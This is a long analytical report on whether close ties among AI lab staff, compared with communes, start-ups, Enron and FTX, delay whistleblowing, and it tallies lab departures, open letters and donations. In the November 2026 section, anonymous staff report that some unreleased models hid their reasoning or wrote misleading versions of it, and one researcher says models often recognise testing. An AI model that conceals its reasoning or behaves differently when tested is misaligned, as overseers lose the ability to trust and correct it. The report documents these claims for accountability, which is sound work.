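Nine successes are a small sample, and most were religious communities of German speakers, who would have found it hard to start again among English-speaking strangers. A commune that lasted for decades also had more time to develop customs and write them down. But *The Success of American Communes* reports that Hugh Gardner found much the same pattern in communes formed shortly before his 1978 study. He scored each commune on what its members contributed, shared and gave up, and the more successful ones demanded more of them.

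Kanter's 1972 book *Commitment and Community*, as summarized by Talking About Organizations, sorts the communes of the 1960s and 1970s into "retreat" and "service" communes. Retreat communes mostly wanted to get away from society, while service communes had a mission to help people outside. The AI labs are closer to service communes, but differ in that few service communes expected to make their members rich.

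### Costly rules

Strict rules might help a commune by keeping out people who don't mean to contribute. Suppose living on a shared farm is worth 10 points to anyone. Giving up meat, alcohol and tobacco is a loss of 4 points for a believer, because she thinks God wants it, and 12 points for a man who came for the free meals. Only the believer joins, and she can trust the other members because they gave up the same things.

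Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. They recorded the demands each commune made on its members, such as rules about food, dress and contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no clear difference to how long they lasted.

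One possible reason is that people can argue about a secular rule. If a commune bans alcohol to improve the harvest, a member can point out that the harvest was poor anyway, but that objection doesn't apply to a ban believed to come from God. The case for building AI carefully at the frontier is closer to a secular rule, because it depends on claims about competitors and risks that staff can dispute. However, the forecasts behind it are hard to test before it is too late, so it is partly shielded from counterevidence, as a religious belief is.

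Labs also mostly lack this kind of filter. Joining one pays extremely well, and an interview coach can teach a candidate to talk about the mission. If commune members trust each other because of demanding rules, lab staff have less reason to assume that their colleagues are sincere. Demanding rules keep out doubters as well as freeloaders, so a commune that has them could have no dissent even if no one suppressed it.

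### Love and turnover

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki studied 120 communes, half urban and half rural, for *Alienation and Charisma* (1980). His team asked members of the urban communes about their relationship with each of the other members, including whether they loved them. Their answers showed what share of pairs in each commune loved each other. Communes where a larger share did had higher turnover and a greater risk of breaking up.

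One reason could be that one departure leads to others. In a commune of ten where 80% of pairs love each other, a member's departure means that about seven of the remaining nine lose someone they love. If 10% of pairs love each other, about one person does. Jealousy could also play a part.

Bradley and Roberts offer a more abstract explanation in *Relational Dynamics of Charismatic Organization*. They argue that when love joins everyone in a group, it dissolves the established structure and releases the energy held in it, and that love and power complement each other. On this theory, a loving group without anyone in charge could easily become unstable. The theory relies heavily on the concept of "energy", and it is unclear how anyone would measure it.

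Vaisey (2008), in *Three Essays on Moral Culture*, used Zablocki's urban data to study what made members feel they belonged to a true community. Fieldworkers had visited 60 communes in six metropolitan areas in 1974 and 1975, and 50 had records complete enough to use. The communes ranged from strict religious households to little more than places to sleep.

Vaisey's measure of community combined a fieldworker's rating with survey answers. One question asked whether members would accept $10,000 in cash, more than $60,000 in today's money, to leave the commune and never live there or with the same people again. The best predictor of community was a shared moral order, meaning that members agreed on beliefs that mattered in daily life, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the measure. Once he controlled for shared beliefs, frequent meals and meetings, crowded rooms and strong leaders either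 made no difference or were associated with a weaker sense of community. But he found that shared beliefs produced a strong sense of community only when combined with certain practical arrangements.

These results don't contradict Zablocki's, because loving particular people is different from feeling part of a community. The groupthink experiments similarly found that cohesion based on liking and cohesion based on a task have different effects. If labs resemble communes, sharing a kitchen won't bind colleagues strongly unless they also share a belief.

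For one item in Vaisey's measure of moral order, members rated their agreement with a statement that they distrusted anything claiming to know how they should live. Groups whose members disagreed scored higher on moral order. The communes with the strongest sense of community therefore tended to have less of the general skepticism that might lead someone to question a leader. Yet only 43% of the communes where the fieldworker saw a strong sense of "we" also had high agreement on ideology, so people can evidently feel that they belong together while disagreeing about a good deal.

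Vaisey warned that agreement among members could be a result of their closeness as well as a cause of it. The sample excluded groups with fewer than five members, which would rule out many of the homes that lab staff share.

### Criticism at Oneida

Some communes encouraged members to criticize one another. Few went further than Oneida, a religious community of about 300 people in New York State that lasted from 1848 to 1881. In its sessions of "mutual criticism", a member sat in silence while a committee, or sometimes a larger group, described his faults.

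The journalist Charles Nordhoff attended one and described it in *The Communistic Societies of the United States* (1875). A young man named Charles turned pale and began to sweat as the complaints about him mounted. The founder, John Humphrey Noyes, then told the group that Charles had been tempted to form an exclusive attachment to a woman who was expecting his child. Oneida considered such attachments selfish. Noyes praised Charles for keeping away from her and letting another man take his place at her side.

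People at Oneida were very frank in criticizing each other for failing to live up to the community's beliefs, but they did not criticize the beliefs themselves, and they did not normally criticize Noyes. Mutual criticism had gone on for thirty years without restraining him when he fled to Canada in 1879, fearing arrest for statutory rape. By then a faction inside the community opposed him, and local clergymen were campaigning against the community.

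The Bruderhof, a Christian community that Zablocki described in *The Joyful Community* (1971), had a gentler rule. Anyone with a complaint about another member had to take it straight to that person and never discuss it behind his back. The rule must have prevented a lot of spiteful gossip, but it also prevented conversations in which two members might discover that they both had doubts about a leader. Around 1960 the Bruderhof went through a crisis in which several hundred people left or were expelled. The rule may not have caused the crisis, but it would have made it hard for anyone to see how much discontent there was.

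A lab can have the same gap. Engineers who harshly criticize each other's code every morning may sincerely describe their workplace as open to criticism, even if nobody there has ever asked the chief executive to cancel a training run.

### Start-ups that ran on attachment

The closest research on companies is a Stanford study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton tracked 167 young Silicon Valley technology firms from 1994 and sorted the founders' plans into five "blueprints", based on what was meant to attach employees to the firm, how it would control their work and how it would choose them.

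Founders with the commitment blueprint wanted employees to feel family-like bonds. They relied on peers and company culture to control the work, and hired people who would fit in. Founders with the "star" blueprint recruited the most talented people and gave them interesting work and a lot of freedom. Anthropic's culture interviews resemble the commitment blueprint, but the company, like other frontier labs, also competes for stars.

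No commitment firm had failed by January 2000, compared with more than 13% of the rest, according to Mindset Online, a business blog. Commitment firms were also five to six times as likely to sell shares to the public as firms with the "engineering" blueprint, the most common one. These figures need some caution because the blog gives the sample as 800 start-ups rather than 167. The perfect survival record is also weaker evidence if there were few commitment firms. If each had a 13% chance of failing, the chance that none would fail is about 4% for 24 firms but 19% for 12.

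In *Originals* (2016), however, the organizational psychologist Adam Grant reports that commitment firms grew more slowly in value than star firms after going public. He thinks this is because strong cultures attract similar people, who then have trouble changing their minds. That is a reasonable guess, but share prices are a very indirect measure of whether anyone dared to disagree.

Burton and O'Reilly, who used data from the same project, distinguish a firm's high-commitment practices from the values its leaders profess. The two could easily differ at a lab, where a chief executive may regularly talk about humanity while the company retains its staff mainly by giving them shares.

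Commitment firms ran into trouble as they grew. Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better for a larger company, but that changing to them from a commitment or star model "proves to be dangerous". Founders sometimes made this change under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that changing how a young firm treats its employees destabilizes it more than replacing the founder as chief executive does, because the treatment of employees is more closely tied to what people think the firm is.

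An earlier paper by Baron, Hannan and Burton, *Labor Pains* (2001), found that such changes increased turnover, especially among the longest-serving employees, which the researchers called the disenchantment of the old guard. Anthropic has grown more than tenfold in three years, so it may be at the stage where this happens. If so, the people who left would include many of those who had the most friends at the company and best remembered what it promised, and they would be well placed to speak up afterward.

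Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* reports that many technology start-ups neglected channels for reporting misbehavior. Only 6.6% of the firms in the Stanford study had the formal personnel management of a typical company, and nearly half left employees to shape the culture and do much of the work of a human resources department. Relying on friends to keep each other in line is a problem when the friends themselves misbehave. Large frontier labs in California must now give at least some employees an anonymous reporting channel.

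### Survival is a poor measure of dissent

Nearly all this research measures how long groups lasted, how many members left or how attached they felt, not whether members who saw something wrong reported it. McPherson and Smith-Lovin (2002), in *Cohesion and membership duration*, explain that cohesion originally meant a group's tendency to keep a stable, committed membership. By that definition, a group can be cohesive because its critics are too frightened to leave or because it listens to them and gives them what they want. *Paradise Lost* follows American communes from 1609 to 1965 and tests how their risk of folding changed with age, but the date a commune folded doesn't show whether its members had complained first.

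Historians could learn more by returning to Kanter's 30 communes and looking for people who complained to a court or legislature, or published their complaints. One was Mary Dyer, who joined the Shakers in New Hampshire with her husband and five children, left without them in 1815, and published an attack on the community in 1818. Her husband, who had stayed, published a reply. A count of such cases, with the date each person moved out, would show whether the communes that demanded most produced fewer public critics or only later ones. It would miss complaints that members settled privately. Historians would also need to compare rates per member per year, because long-lived communes had more time to produce critics.

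A better study of modern companies would begin before anything went wrong. Researchers would recruit several dozen start-ups in their first year and ask employees every six months who their friends and housemates were, whether they had seen serious wrongdoing and whom they had told. The researchers would have to keep interviewing employees who left. Because they would record friendships before any wrongdoing occurred, they could largely avoid the federal survey's uncertainty about cause and effect.

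### Enron

Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, is a common example of a corporate cult. In *Charismatic Leadership and Corporate Cultism at Enron* (2005), Dennis Tourish and Naheed Vatcha argue that the company shared many features with cults. Its leaders encouraged admiration for themselves and promoted a grand vision, recruits went through intense selection, and the company punished people who disagreed. Managers graded employees against one another, and the bottom 15% or so risked losing their jobs. An employee who questioned a deal could expect its backers to help decide her grade.

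Yet several people objected. Vince Kaminski, who ran a research group that assessed risk, opposed a partnership through which Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, did business with the company. Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, moved the group to another part of the company. Jeff McMahon, the treasurer, complained to Skilling about Fastow's conflicts of interest in March 2000 and soon had a different job. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president who had worked for Fastow, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in a letter that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days, an outside lawyer was advising the company on the risks of firing her. She had not gone to a regulator, and the public learned of her letter when congressional investigators released it in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

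Tourish and Vatcha started from Enron's collapse and relied on other people's accounts, so they can't show that companies with the same features usually go wrong. Friendship also plays little part in the Enron they describe. A grading system in which one colleague's success endangers another is likely to weaken ties, and staff had plenty of money at stake. The case is better evidence that leaders can defeat dissent just by reassigning the dissenters.

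### The FTX penthouse

The people in charge of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, lived together. The founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, shared a penthouse in the Bahamas with about nine others, and several of them had known each other for years. Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, had met Bankman-Fried at a mathematics camp. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, was a high school friend of Bankman-Fried's brother. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had dated him. Many of them were committed to effective altruism and planned to give away much of their money.

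Alameda had spent billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Wang and Ellison admitted that they had taken part. Two other friends described how they found out:

- Adam Yedidia, a college friend who worked at FTX and lived in the penthouse, learned in June 2022 that Alameda owed the exchange about $8 billion. He asked Bankman-Fried about it after a game of padel, a sport similar to tennis. Bankman-Fried told him that they were no longer "bulletproof" and that fixing this might take between six months and three years. Yedidia testified that he trusted him to handle it. He resigned in November, when he learned that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its lenders.
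- Singh said he grasped the size of the hole in September 2022 and confronted Bankman-Fried on the penthouse balcony. He thought about leaving but feared that this would bring the company down. He stayed, and later took about $3.7 million from it to buy a house.

Both men talked to their friend first, as the research on friendship predicts. Neither told an outsider while he lived there and the company was running. Leaked details of Alameda's balance sheet, which the news site CoinDesk published on November 2, started the collapse. On November 9, the day after FTX stopped paying out withdrawals, Ellison spoke from an office in Hong Kong and told Alameda's staff what had happened. The same day Ryan Salame, who helped run FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, told the local regulator. Wang met American prosecutors soon after he flew home.

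Bankman-Fried denied intending to defraud anyone. He testified that he had made mistakes in managing risk and had believed Alameda was allowed to borrow the money. The jury convicted him on all seven counts.

Other things besides friendship could also explain the silence. Wang, Ellison and Singh had committed crimes, so reporting the fraud would have meant reporting themselves. Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his moral philosophy, in which the right act was whatever did the most good. That sounds like using a mission as an excuse, though she was a cooperating witness who hoped for a shorter sentence.

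Some people outside the penthouse apparently noticed sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the spring of 2022, staff at LedgerX, an American subsidiary, found code that gave Alameda special treatment. Their chief risk officer raised it with her boss, who took it to Singh, and she lost her job that August. LedgerX's later owner said it had found no evidence that the staff knew of code that let Alameda take customers' assets. If the Journal is right, the complaint came from people outside the circle and went no further than Singh, who was part of it.

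In 2018, before FTX existed, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and a large part of its staff left, partly over what she later called concerns about risk management and business ethics. Time magazine reported in 2023 that people from this group had warned prominent effective altruists about Bankman-Fried. Like the founders of Anthropic, they had allies and left together. They took their concerns mostly to people they knew, and customers outside the effective altruism community didn't hear about them.

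### Accounts from groups close to AI safety

Former members of several smaller organizations around the AI safety community have published accounts of working, and often living, with their colleagues. None of these organizations was a frontier lab, and the events are disputed.

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in the Bay Area in 2011 to study psychology and find ways to improve the world. In October 2021, two years after the original organization broke up, Zoe Curzi published an essay about her time there. She described long "debugging" sessions in which members examined one another's private thoughts, sometimes with a person who had power over their work. These sessions are the nearest modern counterpart to Kanter's mortification. Curzi also wrote that, as the group dissolved, members came under pressure to accept an informal agreement about what they would say.

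A few weeks before Curzi's essay, someone using a pseudonym had posted a list of claims about Leverage on the forum LessWrong. Anders responded to Curzi's essay by saying he was sorry about what she had been through. Another former member, Cathleen, published a long defense of the project in December 2021. An inquiry that Leverage commissioned reported in 2022 that members' experiences had varied widely and that a few had been very bad.

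Days after Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor wrote about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which she had left in 2017, and the group of friends and organizations around it. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of AI. Taylor described secrecy about research, pressure not to ask questions, and mental health crises, including her own. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a separate circle of friends who encouraged people to distrust those institutions, though he later softened parts of this. Taylor said in her title that Curzi's essay had inspired hers, so Curzi's decision to speak seems to have made it easier for Taylor to write about a different organization.

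At Nonlinear, which supports AI safety projects, employees lived and traveled with the founders. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, published allegations from two pseudonymous former employees who had left the previous year. They said the founders had paid them very little, isolated them from friends and family, and made them afraid to speak. Emerson Spartz, one of the founders, had threatened to sue Pace if he published. In December Nonlinear published a long reply, with screenshots, calling the central claims false or misleading. It said it had encouraged the employees to see friends and family, and that their pay looked low only because the company had also covered their living and travel costs.

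In all three cases, the former members whose accounts became public had moved out or left the group about one to four years earlier. That fits the idea that living with colleagues delays disclosure. But satisfied members seldom publish long essays about an old job, and people who complained quietly and got what they wanted had nothing to publish.

We also can't separate the effects of housing from those of employment in these cases, because people at Leverage and Nonlinear tended to lose their home and job at about the same time. Lab staff can often leave a job without losing their home, as when a researcher shares a house with people from three different companies. It would be useful to know whether people in her position speak up sooner than those who live only with colleagues.

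## What departures and disclosures at AI labs show

Since the start of 2024, researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta and voiced some criticism publicly, and others have criticized their employers without leaving. If close ties keep staff quiet, the critics should mostly be people who had few friends at the company or who waited until they had left. If ties make it easier to speak up, critics should come forward in groups that already knew each other. If money and contracts matter more, criticism should come once people have little left to lose financially or legally.

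### Two farewells at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. They announced their resignations within hours of each other in May 2024. Sutskever praised the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build artificial general intelligence safely. Sam Altman called him a dear friend. A few days later Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

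Sutskever had also complained, but only inside OpenAI. In October 2025 he confirmed under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had criticized a friend to the people who could remove Altman, but said nothing against him in public until a court required it. That is what one would expect if friendship discourages disclosure more than internal dissent. But Sutskever had other possible reasons to stay quiet in public. He owned OpenAI shares, the company was still asking departing employees to sign its exit agreement, and he was about to seek investors for a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

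Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, resigned at the same time as the two men. She wrote that she shared their concerns but had decided independently and resigned a few hours before hearing their news. The timing alone could suggest that she had followed them. People who work in the same place see the same problems, so resignations can cluster without anyone influencing anyone else.

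Later that year, one departure does seem to have contributed to another. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for very powerful AI, left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage wrote that no lab was ready and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left about a month later. She told colleagues that changes at the company and the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture had unsettled her.

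Staff who stayed had also seen that people could be fired over alleged leaks. When OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, it reportedly also fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher working on reasoning (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*). Silicon UK noted that it was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Colleagues who don't know what counts as a leak may avoid sharing even information they are allowed to share.

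### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked them to support open criticism, and not to punish anyone who revealed confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

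The signers' choices about anonymity are the most useful part of the letter for judging what keeps people quiet. Of the eleven signers from OpenAI, all four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signers, both named, were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda wrote that he had signed to support the principle and had nothing he wanted to warn about.

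Four of the five current employees who signed did so anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. If employment made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that leaving frees people to use their names. It does fit with what the signers said about retaliation.

The letter also gives some support to the view that ties help. The anonymous signers presumably had to trust at least one other person with their names, so that someone could confirm they worked at OpenAI. Former colleagues were the obvious people to trust, and one of them, Kokotajlo, helped organize the letter. But this did not require close friendship, and there is little public information about how well the signers knew each other.

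OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial", Platformer reported. Platformer also pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to The New York Times. He said some employees believed Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper safety review. The complaint was small, but only an insider could have made it. Microsoft denied running the test, then conceded a few days later that it had run one in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

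### Departures from several labs

In January 2025, about two months after leaving OpenAI, Steven Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", but he did not accuse anyone. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published the farewell letter he had sent his colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't say whose actions he meant, and a letter like that is unlikely to end anyone's friendships.

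KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* covers more pointed criticism from the same month. Researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned and wrote in a newspaper essay that advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to manipulate users. The same week, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed the safety executive who had objected to a product launch. An engineer wrote that he finally felt the existential threat of AI.

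At xAI, a former employee told The Verge anonymously that safety was "a dead org". At Meta, the best-known critic was Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist. After leaving, he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company had fudged some test results for its Llama 4 model. His disclosure was one of the most specific by a senior figure at any lab, though he has long argued that fears of AI destroying humanity, which motivate many of the others who have spoken out, are overblown.

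Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local. He objected to a decision that executives had made and outsiders already knew about, so he didn't have to reveal a secret or blame the people he worked with.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleague who stayed

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He spent about three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. More than 100 million people saw his posts within a day or so.

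According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not say it was fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision on their own.

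Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest, and the whistleblower left two months too early to receive any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He kept his OpenAI shares, which could have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he attacked both companies, and anything that slowed the whole industry would probably make those shares less valuable. The value of the shares he gave up is not public. His behavior is hard to explain if money decides who speaks, since he could have waited eight or nine weeks and then said the same thing.

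He had also been at Anthropic for too short a time to make many close friends there, which would fit the view that personal ties keep people from speaking out. But he had worked at OpenAI for much longer and criticized it just as harshly. It is not known how many friends he had at either company, or whether he raised his concerns with managers before he resigned.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He said that models now often recognize when someone is testing them, and that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. Coxon was warning about a danger he thought the whole industry was creating and did not report any particular misconduct, though he is often called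 a whistleblower.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who kept his job after the reply, believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

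His estimate barely challenged his employer, since Dario Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Saying there was no plan was bolder, because customers and investors might reasonably expect one. The exchange shows that at least one senior employee could support a critic publicly without resigning. A junior employee might not have felt as free to do so, particularly if the critic had named the people responsible.

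*'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) mentions two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) mentions several. Even ten would have been a tiny share of a company with thousands of staff. The rest may have disagreed, agreed privately, or wanted to avoid arguing with colleagues online.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, but he says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He also writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's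 partly through luck. He calls Coxon "Jacob", as Hubinger did, but first names are weak evidence of friendship at a technology company. Speaking after Coxon was probably easier for Benton than speaking first, whether or not they were friends.

### Robinson, three dismissals and Bengio's appeal

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. This reply is weak evidence against his claim, because a bad culture could be the reason a company adds controls. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it published.

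On October 1 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers who it said had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (relayed by Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

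Outsiders can't tell how serious the alleged breach was or whether the posts had anything to do with the dismissals. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff. But labs routinely work with outside evaluators, and because the field is small, an employee may have friends at one. After October, asking such a friend to check a worrying result probably looked much riskier, even to someone who had never posted anything.

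Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to a different kind of tie, the one between teacher and student. His October 8 article, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), is addressed to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". Critics say something similar about lab staff, but Bengio was a professor who had no shares in a lab and didn't work beside a housemate, so attachment to the work itself was apparently enough to bias him.

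A former teacher's opinion may influence a researcher more than a stranger's petition. It is not known whether anyone has resigned because of Bengio's appeal. If many resigned, the labs would lose the staff most likely to object from inside.

### Staff who opposed their president

The best-documented success by staff who stayed concerned a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections). Staff said the company's leaders were using the donation to try to block AI regulation, though Leading the Future says it supports federal rules.

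At a meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, about company president Greg Brockman's political giving, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed staff a draft of a public statement, as Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The published version said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. He and his wife had given $25 million but never gave the other $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

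Staff then donated their own money to oppose the same group. Seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, but $200,000 of it came from one of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He gave at least $428,000 in all to such groups and candidates. OpenAI allows employees to donate in a personal capacity, so the donors broke no rule, but federal filings would show their names.

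Mission Local reviewed the filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom Leading the Future spent millions to defeat. Seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who had written an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. At Anthropic, 45 employees gave Bores $254,000 and 34 gave Wiener $200,000. But Amodei had donated $1 million to a group on the same side, so Anthropic employees who gave to Bores were agreeing with their boss. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that staff contributed to federal races.

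The donors were a small minority, unusual in that they could give away more than most people earn in a year. Their wealth complicates the argument that money keeps staff quiet. Employees have a reason to stay silent while their shares might still lose value, but they can more easily risk annoying the company's president once they have money in the bank. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have been offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their scarcity gives them great influence over their employers. Few junior engineers are protected by such wealth or influence.

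Staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward backing some of it, including a California auditing bill. A spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that the speed of the technology drove the company's positions. Both accounts could be true. Guardrails Alliance credits Brockman's reversal to pressure inside and outside the company, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

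### Signing a letter from inside

Far more employees have signed public letters than have resigned or donated. In February 2026 more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the number later reached nearly a thousand. The signers asked their employers to side with a competitor while those employers were negotiating with the Pentagon.

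"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, asked the US government to help build the tools that would be needed to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures from lab employees, and Willison later gave 1,324. The blogger thezvi relays a count made on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026):

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
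|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |

LinkedIn's staff numbers are unreliable, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in the share of staff who signed the letter. Anthropic selecting staff for their beliefs could explain it, as could friends passing the letter around. A simpler explanation is that Amodei signed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so staff who signed there were hardly defying their leaders either. Substantial numbers of Meta staff signed, while thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

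Staff have spoken more frankly when anonymous. In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *AI employees sound alarm*. They said many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Researchers with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

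### The cases side by side

| Case | Raised inside first | When and with whom | Money at stake | Colleagues' or company's response | Known personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, for a long time | After resigning, alone | Not known | Altman agreed there was more to do | Not known |
| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, in a memo to directors | Under oath in 2025, alone | OpenAI shares, value not known | Altman praised him | Friend of Altman and Brockman |
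| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Not known for most signers | 5 employed, 8 after leaving; together | OpenAI shares for some signers | OpenAI welcomed debate | Mostly not known |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Advising leaders was his job | On leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Worked closely with Campbell |
| Adler, OpenAI, 2025 | Not known | After leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Not known |
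| LeCun, Meta, 2026 | Not known | After leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Not known | On leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Not known | On leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Not known | On leaving, alone | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Not known | On leaving, alone | Gave up unvested shares, kept OpenAI shares | At least two colleagues agreed publicly | Not known |
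| Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Not known | While employed, in reply to Coxon | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Benton, Anthropic, 2026 | Not known | After leaving, prompted by Coxon | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Not known | After quitting | Not known | OpenAI said it was strengthening controls | Not known |
| Three dismissed researchers, OpenAI, 2026 | Not known | Posted while employed | Their jobs | OpenAI alleged a breach of trust | Not known |
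| Staff against Brockman's donations, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, at a staff meeting | While employed, together | Their jobs and own donations | Brockman stopped giving | Not known |

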